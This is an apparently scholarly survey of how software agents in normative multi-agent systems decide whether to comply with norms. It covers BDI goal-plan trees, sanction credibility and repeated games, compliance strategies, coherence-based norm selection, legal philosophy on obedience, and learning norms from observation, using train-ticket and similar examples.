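| Go to work | Take the train | always | medium speed, sustainable |
| Deal with the ticket norm | Do nothing (violate) | the agent is a paying passenger | anticipated fine 1.5, loss of reputation |
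| Deal with the ticket norm | Buy a ticket (conform) | the agent is a paying passenger | cost 1, for the public good |
| Deal with the ticket norm | Do nothing (norm doesn't apply) | the agent is not a paying passenger | none |

The programmer then links the train plan to the norm's tree at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. When the agent reaches that point, it must choose a branch of the norm's tree, and if it chooses to conform, it buys a ticket before continuing. The link also passes the valuings of the norm's branches up to the train plan. Without these valuings, the agent would treat the train as free and learn of the fare only after rejecting the car.

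At run time, the agent chooses between plans by applying preferences to the valuings. In the demonstration, it compares speed first and cost second. An agent that values sustainability treats a sustainable option as one step faster, which puts the train level with the car, so cost decides between them. The agent also multiplies the price of the ticket by a factor that reflects its attitude to public spending. The three outcomes of the demonstration follow from this factor and the cost of driving:

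- With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5. This is less than the anticipated fine of 1.5, so the agent takes the train and buys a ticket.
- With a factor of 2, the ticket counts as 2. The agent takes the train without one.
- With a factor of 1 and a cost of driving below 1, the agent drives, because both ways of taking the train cost more.

The demonstration's preferences don't include reputation, so the loss of reputation on the violating branch of the tree has no effect. An agent that doesn't value sustainability always prefers a fast option to the train, and no change in the fare or the fine would alter its choice. A programmer could replace these preferences.

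A norm that forbids an action has a slightly different tree. If the norm bans phone calls on the train, the programmer replaces every phone call in the agent's plans with a link to the norm's tree. The violating branch makes the call, the conforming branch skips it, and the third branch makes the call because the norm doesn't apply. A later step may depend on the skipped call. For example, an agent that was going to phone for a taxi from the station still needs a way to get to work.

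The method also lets an agent decide to violate a norm while pursuing a goal if its plan fails. In another example, the agent can work from home or go to the office. It prefers to stay at home, but norms limit this to three days a week and favour attending certain meetings in person, so it sets out for the office. If the journey fails and it is going to be late for a meeting, it works from home after all, because being on time now matters more than the norm.

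Winikoff and colleagues implemented the ticket scenario in Jason. The branches of each tree become ordinary Jason plans with an extra condition called "best", which is true when the agent prefers no other usable plan for the same goal. A link takes one line of code. When the agent is about to go to the station, this line suspends the goal of getting to work, deals with the ticket norm, and resumes the journey. In a BDI language without Jason's features, the programmer can write the norm's goal directly into the train plan. None of this requires changes to the platform.

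The method handles prohibitions on states poorly because ordinary BDI platforms don't look ahead. ν-BDI can check such norms because it simulates its plans in advance. Winikoff and colleagues suggest adding similar look-ahead or summarising each plan's effects for the agent. New norms are also a problem because each one needs a new tree, and the agent would have to add plans while running, which the 2009 interpreter could already do.

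### Carrying out only compliant actions

An agent that has decided to comply with a norm must still act on that decision. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a search-and-rescue robot that goes from room to room in a building. It joins a team with a norm that each robot must tell the others it has surveyed a room before it moves to another. Even if the robot adopts the goal of informing the others, its existing rules for exploring the building might send it to the next room first.

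The norm can be written in linear temporal logic. In simplified form, it is

$$\Box\big(\text{surveyed}\rightarrow(\text{report before leave})\big),$$

where $\Box$ means "always". A standard translation turns this into rules about single steps. After the robot has surveyed a room, it keeps a marker showing that it still owes the others a message. As long as the marker is present, the robot must not leave.

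*A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent whose ordinary program proposes one or more actions at each step. The agent may take any proposed action that satisfies the norms. If none does, it may take any other action it can perform that satisfies them, such as sending a message or waiting. If there is no such action, it stops. The 2013 version limited these alternatives to actions that a norm might at some point require, so an agent could get stuck when the norms forbade everything its program proposed but didn't require anything else.

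An agent that stops instead of taking a forbidden step is "weakly" compliant. The 2015 paper gives an example of why this may not be enough. A patient's family has told a care robot to leave the room as soon as they enter, and a physician has told it to hold a device on request. If the family enters just as the physician asks for help, the robot cannot do both. If it stops, it remains weakly compliant but disobeys both instructions. "Strong" compliance requires every step to satisfy the norms, so stopping here would not qualify.

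van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent complies strongly exactly when it never reaches a state of conflict. In such a state, every way of continuing runs into one of three problems: the norms require an action that the agent cannot perform, require and forbid the same action, or require two actions at once. Some sets of norms can never cause a conflict. If all the norms forbid actions, the agent can always wait. Obligations to act are safe if the agent can perform the required action whenever an obligation applies and no two obligations apply together. Norms that require one action before another, like the search robot's, are safe too.

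These proofs show that the agent complies with its norms, but not that it gets anything done. The search robot could satisfy its norm by waiting in the first room forever. To save computation, the agent also considers only its next step, so it can end up in a conflict that it might have avoided. For example, the care robot wouldn't avoid a conflict by asking the physician to come at a time outside visiting hours.

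### Which agents can add steps, violate or switch

Winikoff and colleagues compare norm-aware systems by the three abilities in the table below. By their count, only their own method offers all three. They don't discuss the work of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, whose method can add steps to a plan but doesn't let an agent violate a norm.

| Approach | Adds steps to comply | Violates knowingly | Switches plans |
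|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck's interpreter | As a separate plan | No | Only by suppressing plans |
| N-2APL | As a separate goal | Yes | No |
| N-Jason | As a separate goal | Yes | Yes |
| NBDI | No | Yes | Yes |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Winikoff and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| van Riemsdijk and colleagues | Yes | No | One action at a time |

Winikoff and colleagues do not count the three systems that respond to an obligation with a separate goal or plan as able to add steps. An N-2APL agent obliged to hold a ticket before the train leaves would buy one, so this seems harsh, but the agent would treat the purchase and the journey as two tasks. It would not add the fare to the cost of the journey and conclude that driving was cheaper. The goal-plan tree makes that comparison possible by linking the two.

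The comparison records what each design allows, not how well it works. Nobody has run these systems on the same problem, and the evidence for most of them is a worked example or a proof. Designs marked "yes" can also have quite different abilities. ν-BDI decides whether to violate norms by counting them, whereas the passenger in the goal-plan tree compares the fine with the fare.

The two most detailed methods also require different work from the programmer. For ν-BDI, the programmer must list the effects of every action, and the agent can then work out where a plan would break a norm. Winikoff and colleagues need no such list, but the programmer has to find every place where a norm might apply and add a link there. If the programmer misses one, the agent can break the norm without detecting the violation. Winikoff and colleagues considered having software find the links, but this would require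 the same list of effects, and they doubt that the benefit would justify the effort. They are probably right for a passenger with a single ticket norm, but for an agent with 100 norms and 300 plans, the programmer would have 30,000 pairs to check. They have not yet tried the method on anything larger than the journey to work.

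## Predicting whether the enforcer will act

Boella and Lesmo argued in 2002 that a sanction is an action somebody takes, so a model shouldn't assume that it follows automatically from a violation. For example, an inspector who finds a passenger without a ticket still has to decide what to do, and may be near the end of a shift or have orders to go easy on tourists. A passenger who multiplies the fine by a fixed detection probability leaves out this decision and assumes that inspections happen at a set rate, whatever anybody wants.

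In *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, Boella and van der Torre describe an agent that treats the normative system, meaning the norms together with whoever enforces them, as another agent with beliefs, desires and goals. Before it acts, the agent predicts whether the system will count its behaviour as a violation and, if so, whether the system will impose the sanction. For example, a guard who finds a passenger without a ticket may accept that the ticket machine was broken and record no violation, or may record one but let the passenger off with a warning.

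Boella and van der Torre attribute goals to the enforcer as a modelling device. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can describe something as having goals if it behaves as though it had them, so the enforcer's program doesn't need to contain any.

### What counts as a sanction-based obligation

Boella and van der Torre's *Contracts in Multiagent Systems* defines an obligation backed by a sanction in six clauses. Agent $a$ must do $x$ in circumstances $Y$, or the system may impose sanction $s$. $V$ is the system's decision to count not doing $x$ as a violation. For the ticket norm, $Y$ is being on the train, $x$ is holding a ticket and $s$ is the fine.

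| Clause | Rule | Whose attitude |
|---|---|---|
| The system wants passengers on the train to hold tickets | $Y\to x$ | System (desire and goal) |
| If a passenger has no ticket, the system wants to count this as a violation | $Y\wedge\neg x\to V$ | System (desire and goal) |
| The system would rather there were no violations | $\neg V$ | System (desire) |
| If the system has counted a violation, it wants to fine the passenger | $Y\wedge V\to s$ | System (desire and goal) |
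| The system would rather not fine anyone | $Y\to\neg s$ | System (desire) |
| The passenger would rather not pay a fine | $Y\to\neg s$ | Passenger (desire) |

The third and fifth clauses prevent the system from punishing people at random. If it fined passengers with tickets as readily as those without, a ticket would not protect against fines. The last clause makes the obligation depend on the agent, so a seller who doesn't mind being expelled has no sanction-based obligation if expulsion is the only penalty.

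When a passenger has no ticket, the definition's fourth and fifth clauses conflict, because the system has both a desire to fine the passenger and a desire not to fine anyone. The definition doesn't specify which desire is stronger, so an obligation can satisfy all six clauses even if the system would never carry out the sanction.

### A game with two moves

Boella and van der Torre show how an agent can use this model to make a decision. A buyer has signed a contract to pay for goods once the seller has shipped them, and a shipping document confirms the shipment. The buyer wants to keep its money and avoid a sanction. It moves first, and then the organisation that enforces the contract responds.

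For each move it could make, the buyer works out which response would leave the organisation with the least important set of unfulfilled wishes. It then compares how the results would affect the buyer itself. This is called recursive modelling because one agent's decision procedure contains a model of another's.

| Buyer | Organisation | Organisation's unfulfilled wishes | Buyer's unfulfilled wishes |
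|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Does nothing | None | Keep the money |
| Does not pay | Records a violation and sanctions it | Payment, no violations, no sanctions | Avoid a sanction |
| Does not pay | Records a violation only | Payment, no violations, a sanction for the violation | None |
| Does not pay | Does nothing | Payment, a record of the violation | None |

In the published example, the organisation considers sanctioning the violation worth the cost, so it prefers the second row to the last. The buyer therefore expects a sanction if it doesn't pay. It would rather lose the money than suffer the sanction, so it pays.

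Now suppose the organisation cares more about avoiding the trouble of imposing a sanction than about punishing the buyer. It will choose one of the last two rows, so the buyer can keep its money and avoid the sanction. A buyer motivated only by sanctions won't pay, even though the contract, the sanction and its own preferences are the same as before. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible, because the party making it would not want to carry it out when the time came.

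Increasing a sanction can make it less credible. Suppose a marketplace threatens to expel sellers who deliver late, and one seller brings in 40% of the marketplace's commission. Expulsion would be a heavy loss for the marketplace as well as the seller, so the seller may reasonably expect to stay. A modest fine would be a more effective threat because the marketplace would be willing to impose it.

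The enforcer's credibility also matters to anyone who relies on others to comply. *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) suggests using the model to work out when an agent should revise its trust. For example, a seller who learns that the organisation has stopped pursuing small debts has reason to ask for payment in advance.

### When somebody watches the enforcer

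An enforcer may also be subject to norms. Boella and van der Torre consider an online community whose members share resources such as file servers. A member wants to download a file from a server whose owner forbids it, but the community's policy obliges the owner to allow the download. To predict the owner's response, the member must also predict what the community's central authority would do to the owner. The authority would treat punishing the member as a violation, and the owner cares more about avoiding a violation than about enforcing its own rule. The member can therefore download the file without being sanctioned.

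In another example, the owner would like to make an exception for the member, but the community requires it to punish every download. The member downloads the file anyway because it wants the file more than it fears the sanction, and the owner imposes the sanction to protect itself. Here the authority makes the owner's threat credible, whereas in the first example it removed the threat.

Boella and van der Torre add that an owner who believed the member was a hacker would punish the download despite the authority. Their rules don't fully support this conclusion. In the example, the download itself causes the damage, so punishing the hacker afterwards can't prevent it. The owner would need another reason to punish, such as discouraging the next hacker.

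### How repeated dealings restore credibility

An enforcer who loses by imposing a sanction today may gain if the sanction persuades others to comply later. Suppose a guard checks every passenger. The guard loses 3 units of utility in time and trouble by writing a fine, and gains 1 for each passenger with a ticket, because that means one fewer complaint from a supervisor. If there were only one passenger, the guard would not fine them.

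Suppose instead that passengers hear how the guard has treated others, and buy tickets until it lets a violator go. If there is always a 90% chance of another passenger, the guard can expect nine more on average. Imposing the fine lowers the guard's payoff by 3 but preserves a benefit of 9, so the threat is credible. If the chance is 70%, the guard can expect only about 2.3 more passengers and does better to let the violator go. The threat becomes credible at 75%.

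This reasoning fails if everyone knows when the dealings will end. Suppose there will be exactly 20 passengers. The guard has no reason to fine the last one, who therefore rides without a ticket whatever happened before. Fining the nineteenth passenger has no effect on the twentieth, so the guard won't do that either. The same argument applies to each earlier passenger, back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten found this result in 1978 for a chain store trying to scare off competitors in one town after another, and it became known as the chain-store paradox.

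Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, re-examined Selten's game after adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. It can then be rational to act tough early to gain a reputation. Suppose a ticket again costs 3 and the fine is 60, and passengers believe that one guard in ten is strict, meaning that it enjoys writing fines. An ordinary guard who lets someone off reveals that it isn't strict, and all later passengers ride free. If it imposes the fine, later passengers still think there is at least a 10% chance that it is strict. Their expected fine is then at least 6, twice the price of a ticket, so they buy one.

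An ordinary guard therefore gains by fining whenever more than three passengers remain. It wouldn't fine the last few, but they buy tickets anyway because they can't rule out that the guard is strict. All 20 passengers buy tickets, although nine in ten guards dislike fining people.

Both examples depend on later passengers learning what the guard did. If they don't, each encounter is like a single game, and fining one passenger has no effect on the next. An agent predicting a sanction should therefore consider who will hear about it and how long the enforcer expects to remain in charge. An online marketplace closing next week, for example, has little to gain from a reputation for strictness.

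### Implementing a norm by changing the game

A system designer faces the opposite problem, which is how to get agents to choose to comply. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, represent each solution as a change to a game. They draw the game as a tree, with a possible move on each branch and a payoff at each end point. In their example, a robot arm must not lift a block that has another block on top of it. Before the designer intervenes, the forbidden move gives the robot a payoff of 1 and the permitted move gives it 0.

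The designer can change this game in several ways:

- Regimentation removes the forbidden branch.
- Perfect enforcement keeps both branches but changes the payoffs, so that the permitted move is always better for the robot.
- Adding an enforcer gives a second player a move after the robot's, in which it either rewards or punishes the robot.
- Changing the norm alters which outcomes count as violations. Any enforcers already in place will then punish the newly forbidden behaviour.

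Grossi and colleagues also propose letting an agent act and then undoing the action if the result is unacceptable. For instance, a system can let players throw a die and cancel any sixes. Otherwise, the designer could prevent sixes only by forbidding all throws.

When the designer adds an enforcer, the result depends on the enforcer's payoffs. Each cell in the table lists the robot's payoff first and the enforcer's second. The enforcer's duty is to punish the forbidden move and reward the permitted one.

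| | Enforcer does its duty | Enforcer does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Robot makes the permitted move | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Robot makes the forbidden move | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The enforcer always gets 1 for doing its duty and 0 otherwise, so the robot expects it to do its duty and makes the permitted move. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player could gain by changing its own move alone. If the designer swapped the enforcer's two payoffs, the only equilibrium would have the robot make the forbidden move and the enforcer reward it.

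The designer must therefore also get the enforcer to comply. Grossi and colleagues write the process as

$$\text{Implement}(X)=\text{Enforce}\big(X\setminus\text{Regiment}(X)\big),$$

where $X$ is a set of norms and $\text{Regiment}(X)$ contains those that the system regiments or enforces automatically. Enforcing the remaining norms adds new norms for the enforcers, so the process, like a chain of sanctions, ends only with regimentation or automatic enforcement. Grossi and colleagues also report an alternative from Boella and van der Torre, in which enforcers control one another. This requires that the enforcers don't cooperate, since two guards could agree to overlook each other's lapses.

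Keeping implementation separate from the norm lets a designer replace a method that doesn't work without rewriting the norm. In *Enforceable Social Laws*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) similarly distinguish choosing a law from choosing the control system that enforces it. They point out that the second choice creates its own computational problems, and also consider monitoring when the system can't observe everything.

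### Knowing the enforcer's motives

Boella and van der Torre argue in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems* that norms must be public to maintain social order. The goals that agents attribute to a normative system are therefore public too, unlike those of an ordinary agent. This is their reply to the objection, raised against recursive modelling, that an agent can't see into the enforcer's mind.

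A passenger can learn from a published rule that the operator wants people to buy tickets and intends to fine those who don't, but usually not how much trouble the operator will take over a fine. The credibility of the threat depends on that. The guard on the train may also have different priorities from the operator. Boella and van der Torre say that the only evidence of an enforcer's goals is whether it imposes sanctions. An agent that has never seen the enforcer respond to a violation may therefore have to guess how the enforcer ranks its goals, much as it would otherwise have to guess the probability of a sanction.

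The agent must also model what the enforcer knows. In the community example, each enforcer has a list of facts it can observe and assumes that everything else has stayed the same. If the list is wrong, the agent may correctly predict how the server's owner would respond to a download but be mistaken about whether the owner will notice it.

Predicting several levels of enforcers can also require a lot of computation. If three enforcers each have ten yes-or-no decisions to make, there are more than a billion combinations. Boella and van der Torre simplify the problem by arranging the agents in a chain. Each agent considers the reaction of the one directly above it, and the chain ends with an authority that nobody watches. Real enforcers may answer to several authorities at once, which would make prediction harder. Errors also accumulate. An agent that predicts each enforcer correctly 90% of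 the time, with independent errors, will be right about all three only 73% of the time.

A passenger who meets a different inspector every few weeks probably needs only one estimate, the chance that an inspector will notice a violation and then act on it. If inspectors check 10% of trips and fine half the violators they find, a violator faces a 5% chance of a fine per trip.

A model of the enforcer is more useful when the enforcer's incentives change. Suppose writing a fine costs a guard 3, and the operator starts paying guards a bonus of 4 for each one. A passenger that relies on how often guards issued fines in the past may take months to notice that they have become stricter. One that models the guards' motives can predict the change as soon as it learns of the bonus.

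## Reasons to obey or disobey besides the sanction

An agent that complies only to avoid sanctions has no reason to buy a ticket for a train that it knows nobody will inspect. Many people would buy one anyway, because they think the price is fair, because other passengers pay, or because they would be ashamed not to. A designer can give software similar reasons, for example through the valuings in a goal-plan tree, but much of the research on compliance focuses on the sanction.

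*A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, argues that some earlier models of how agents decide whether to comply are special cases and cannot represent the different ways autonomous agents respond to norms. In some of these models, the agent works out how much it would gain or lose by complying. In another, by Boella and Lesmo, the decision depends on the chance of being caught.

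### Nine strategies

Their alternative starts from the agent's motivations, meaning the desires and preferences that determine how important each of its goals is. A punishment matters only if it damages a goal the agent cares about. Lopez y Lopez (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, gives the example of a norm of wearing fashionable clothes, with social rejection as the punishment. The norm has no hold on somebody who doesn't mind being rejected. The same work describes nine strategies for deciding whether to obey a norm:

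| Strategy | The agent obeys a norm if |
|---|---|
| Social | the norm applies to it |
| Rebellious | (it never obeys) |
| Fearful | the norm carries any punishment, even a harmless one |
| Greedy | the norm carries any reward, even a useless one |
| Pressured | the punishment would damage more important goals than obeying would |
| Opportunistic | the reward would help more important goals than obeying would damage |
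| Simple imitation | another agent has obeyed it |
| Reasoned imitation | it has seen others gain by obeying or suffer for disobeying |
| Reciprocation | those who benefit have obeyed norms that benefited the agent |

A pressured agent weighs sanctions when it decides whether to obey a norm. It ignores any norm whose punishment wouldn't affect it, even if obeying would harm none of its goals. For example, it wouldn't stand on the right of an escalator. A designer can avoid this by combining strategies, so that the agent obeys every norm that doesn't conflict with its goals and weighs punishments and rewards for the rest.

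Lopez y Lopez describes a selfish agent as one that combines two strategies, obeying if it fears the punishment or wants the reward. However, the formal definition joins the two conditions with "and", so a norm with a painful fine and no reward meets neither the definition for obeying nor the one for disobeying.

Lopez y Lopez also rejects the idea of complying because an enforcer intends to punish, arguing that the enforcer cannot form this intention before it knows what the agent will do. This objection is weak, because a guard can intend to fine anyone without a ticket before meeting any passengers, and a passenger can predict what the guard would do.

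Lopez y Lopez simulated societies of social, rebellious and selfish agents, and of "social-selfish" agents that use the combination described above. In societies of only one type, rebellious agents achieved the smallest share of their own goals because nobody did anything for anyone else, and social agents did better than selfish ones. In mixed societies, rebellious agents did better than the other agents because they benefited from the others' compliance.

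The rebellious agents did well even though the simulation applied every punishment. But the simulation assigned punishments at random, and it used the same list of conflicts between goals to determine how much obeying and being punished each harmed an agent's goals. In the tests where obeying did no harm, punishment did none either. A designer who matched punishments to violations might get the opposite result.

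### Joining, staying and adopting norms

Motivations also affect whether an agent becomes subject to a norm. In López y López, Luck and d'Inverno's *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, an agent joins a society if the goals membership would help are at least as important to it as the goals its new duties would damage. For example, an agent that wants to search a private database may first have to accept norms on confidentiality and copyright. By joining, it adopts these norms, recognising them as its responsibilities, though it can still decide later to break one.

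For López y López and colleagues, a member of a society adopts a new norm if the norm is addressed to that member, the member hasn't already adopted it, a recognised authority issued it, and the member has a reason to stay in the society. The norm doesn't have to serve the common good. A business owner may issue rules purely for profit, and employees adopt them as long as they want to keep their jobs.

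An agent may stay in a society because membership still serves its goals or because it has ties to other members. It may have decided to fulfil a duty, such as repaying a loan, or it may belong to a group of friends, one of whom needs help. Another member may be threatening it, or it may owe another member a favour. In this model, an agent owes a favour when another agent has benefited it by obeying a norm that carried neither a punishment nor a reward. Obeying under threat doesn't count. If the society attached a fine to such a norm, everyone might go on obeying it, but their obedience would no longer create favours, and the agent would lose a reason to stay.

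### Choosing norms that fit together

These strategies consider norms one at a time. Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, adds a method for choosing a set of norms that fits the agent's beliefs and desires. Her example is a software assistant that plans a driver's routes and must decide which traffic norms to respect.

The assistant first calculates its willingness to comply with each norm:

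$$\theta_{\text{will}}=\frac{w_1\theta_{\text{interest}}+w_2\theta_{\text{expectation}}+w_3\theta_{\text{emotion}}}{w_1+w_2+w_3}$$

The agent weighs three factors: how much it wants what the norm requires, how much it cares about the sanction and any reward, and the emotions that a violation would cause. Each factor ranges from −1 to 1, and the weights represent the agent's personality.

Suppose the driver must slow down in heavy rain but wants to show off a fast new car, so interest is −0.9. The driver is also rich and hardly minds paying a penalty, so expectation is only 0.25. With equal weights, emotion would have to exceed 0.65 to make the willingness positive. Shame is one of the emotions counted, and it depends on how important other agents have said the norm is.

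Criado Pacheco reports that in simulations, emotional factors sustained compliance with more norms than rational factors did. The design probably contributes to this result, because shame can only favour compliance, while self-interest can also favour violation.

The second step applies the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence. The assistant draws a graph of its beliefs, norms and desires. Positive links join items that support each other, negative links join items that conflict, and each link has a weight for its strength. The assistant then divides the items into accepted and rejected ones. A positive link is satisfied if its two items are both accepted or both rejected, and a negative link is satisfied if one is accepted and the other rejected. The score is the total weight of the satisfied links, ignoring their signs, divided by the number of links in the graph.

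In the worked example, the duty to slow down in heavy rain conflicts with a permission to keep up speed on a dry road. The assistant has lost contact with its weather service and its sensors, so it can't rule out either norm. The conflict has a weight of 0.75. The duty is linked to the belief that the user is a driver (0.38), to the general rule behind the duty (0.35) and to the desire to slow down (0.29). The permission is linked to the same belief (0.5) and to its own general rule (0.1).

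| What the assistant rejects | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 |
| The permission | 0.30 |
| The duty | 0.23 |
| The duty, its general rule and the desire to slow down | 0.33 |

Criado Pacheco compares the first three options and concludes that the assistant should drop the permission. But the published definition also counts a positive link as satisfied when both its ends are rejected. This makes the fourth option better than the first three, so the assistant would keep the permission and drop the duty. Criado Pacheco's conclusion is correct only if the assistant has to keep its general rules.

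With this method, unlike a fixed ranking, the agent's choice can change when its beliefs change. In the earlier *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, Criado, Argente and colleagues also used it to decide whether a norm still applies when the agent has conflicting evidence, such as one report of rain and another that the rain has stopped. However, small changes to the graph can reverse the result, and a driver would find it hard to see why. The penalty for speeding is not in the graph and affects the result only indirectly, through the strength of the desire to slow down.

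### Holmes's bad man and Hart's rule-follower

Legal philosophers had a similar dispute long before software agents existed. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to understand the law, and nothing else, to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what the courts are likely to do to him. To the bad man, a fine for an act is no different from a tax on it. A passenger agent that compares the fare with the expected fine reasons the same way.

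The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that explaining obedience by sanctions alone leaves out people who are willing to do what the law requires once they are told what it is. They treat the rule itself as a reason to act and to criticise anyone who breaks it, including themselves. A driver who accepts the rule treats a red light as a reason to stop, while an observer may treat it as a sign that cars will probably stop.

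Holmes was recommending a way to study law and did not claim that everyone is a bad man. But Hart's objection also applies to the judges whose decisions the bad man tries to predict. Predicting their own ruling doesn't help judges who want to know what the law requires.

Hart's point also matters for chains of software enforcers. An inspector that accepts the duty to fine violators as a reason in itself can end such a chain without automatic enforcement. But the operator would have to know that the inspector accepts this duty, which is easier if the operator built the inspector than if it came from outside.

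A "social" agent that obeys every norm is closer to Hart's rule-follower than to the bad man, but it lacks the critical attitude Hart describes. It obeys because its programmer chose that strategy, and it does not evaluate whether other agents should obey.

### A fine at the day-care centre

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that introducing a fine can reduce compliance. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), they studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with children whose parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, late pick-ups rose to about twice their previous level, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. There was no such rise at the four centres that never had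 a fine.

One explanation is that parents had felt bad about imposing on the teachers until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. They came to see the fine as a price, as Holmes's bad man would. Dropping the fine then made the service free but didn't bring back the guilt.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which parents were thinking about sanctions all along. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and may have feared something worse than losing 10 shekels. They learned from the fine that the centre's response would be mild. They still knew this after the fine was dropped, so the lasting increase in lateness fits both explanations.

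The fine was also small, and a much larger one would probably have reduced lateness. The study is therefore evidence against assuming that any fine helps, but not against deterrence in general.

Most of the agent designs cannot reproduce the first explanation. In Criado Pacheco's formula, a fine that the agent dislikes adds to its willingness to comply and leaves its shame unchanged. To behave like the parents in that explanation, the agent would have to give shame less weight once breaking the norm had a price. An agent that weighs only sanctions can't show the effect, because it has no other reason to comply that the fine could displace.

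### Agents with unknown motives

Sanctions have an advantage in open systems because, as Criado Pacheco points out, the operator cannot give the agents a norm as a belief or a goal. A fine doesn't require the agents to share any values. A seller who sees nothing wrong with late delivery may still deliver on time to avoid one. The simulated rebels also show that relying on goodwill is dangerous when newcomers can exploit it.

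This is a good reason for an operator to have sanctions, but a weaker reason to build agents that respond only to sanctions. An owner who controls an agent's program can make it put compliance first, and the operator can still fine it as a safeguard. If the Haifa result carries over to such agents, a small fine might do harm by displacing better reasons to comply, so the operator has some interest in knowing why its members comply.

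### Four kinds of disobedience

An enforcer that fines every violator in the same way learns little about their reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that institutions distinguish four kinds of disobedience, partly by the argument the agent offers. A justification is a reason not to sanction the agent. An explanation is an account of how the disobedience came about, and an excuse shows that obeying was outside the agent's control.

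| Kind | Example | What the agent expects | What it can say for itself | How the institution should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | To escape the fine, or to gain more than it costs | An explanation or excuse, but no justification | Impose the sanction and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | No sanction | A justification | Record the violation but waive or reduce the sanction |
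| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts to promote cancer checks and acceptance of breastfeeding | A sanction now, and pressure to change the norm | An explanation of why the norm should change | Impose the sanction and log the protest for a review of the norm |
| Trolling | A car always exceeds the speed limit to show that its rich owner can ignore the law | A sanction, which is the point of the violation | Nothing | Impose the sanction, ignore the case when reforming norms, and review the sanctions |

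Only the direct violator behaves like the passenger who compares a fare with a fine. The taxi with a sick passenger would speed whether or not anybody was watching. A higher fine might even encourage the troll, since paying it would display more wealth, so suspending the car's licence would probably work better.

Slavkovik and colleagues also show how an activist might decide to protest. For each pair of options, the agent separately adds up the weight of the reasons for one and the weight of the reasons against the other. An option is acceptable if the reasons for it are at least as strong as those against it, and required if the reasons against the alternative are stronger than the reasons for the alternative.

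In the example, the reasons for protesting instead of obeying are public health (3), pressure for reform (3) and taking an open stand (2), which total 8. The reasons against protesting total 3, including 2 for the sanction, so protest is acceptable. It is also required, because the reasons against obeying total 5 and those for obeying total only 4.

The sanction counts both for obeying and against protesting. If its weight doubled to 4 on each side, the reasons for obeying would total 6, so protest would still be acceptable but no longer required. Protest would become unacceptable only if the sanction's weight were above 7. These weights are only illustrative, but an agent that reasons this way can give a sanction substantial weight and still break the norm.

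The institution processes each case in three stages. It first determines which norms applied and whether the agent broke one. If so, it checks the agent's argument against the evidence and classifies the violation. It then applies the response for that type of violation. A violation that meets no other definition counts as direct, so a protester whose explanation the institution doesn't accept gets an ordinary sanction and no review of the norm.

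This gives agents a reason to misrepresent their motives. At a minimum, the institution accepts an argument if it is relevant, consistent with the agent's account and not contradicted by reliable evidence. A taxi that speeds to save time could claim a medical emergency that nobody can check. It could also invent an excuse, such as a faulty speed sensor, so that the violation is treated as unintentional and gets a milder response. An agent counts as a troll only if it offers no argument, so a troll could enter the reform process by claiming to protest. The operator could demand stronger proof before waiving a sanction, but this would also punish some agents in real emergencies.

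Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the proposal experimentally. They argue that a toy system in a narrow domain would have taught them no more about the proposal's weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. They also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave appeals against its decisions to future work. Even a small simulation could measure how often sanction-driven agents passed off direct violations as justified exceptions, and how many honest agents lost their waivers when the institution demanded more proof.

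## Learning norms from observed sanctions

In some countries, train passengers must stamp their ticket in a machine on the platform before boarding. A visitor who doesn't know this can buy a ticket and still break the norm. The visitor might learn the norm by watching other people stop at the machine, or by seeing an inspector fine somebody who didn't. Most of the agents described so far could not learn in either way, because a programmer or an institution gave them their norms in a formal notation. An agent entering a society with unwritten norms has to infer them from what other agents do and what happens to them.

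### Why sanctions are weak evidence

Sanctions distinguish a norm from a habit, but they are rare where most agents obey. If 2% of passengers don't stamp their tickets and inspectors catch 5% of those, only one passenger in a thousand is fined, and a visitor who watches 200 passengers has an 18% chance of seeing a fine. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) consider it difficult or even impossible to learn norms from violations when agents largely comply.

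A sanction also seldom shows which rule the violator broke. If the fined passenger had an unstamped ticket, a dog and both feet on the seat, the fine is consistent with three norms. Another fine, for someone with an unstamped ticket and no dog, would narrow the possibilities, but the visitor might have to watch another thousand passengers to see one. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that people often punish in even less specific ways, such as silence, avoidance or exclusion. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) note in *Normative Modules* that sanctions may also happen in private. A newcomer then has even fewer examples to learn from.

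### Learning from what others avoid

Oren and Meneguzzi propose learning norms from agents that comply with them. The observer knows which plans are available to everyone. It watches an agent, works out the agent's goal, and generates the other plans that would have achieved it. If people flying from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, there may be a norm against it. A step that everyone includes may be obligatory.

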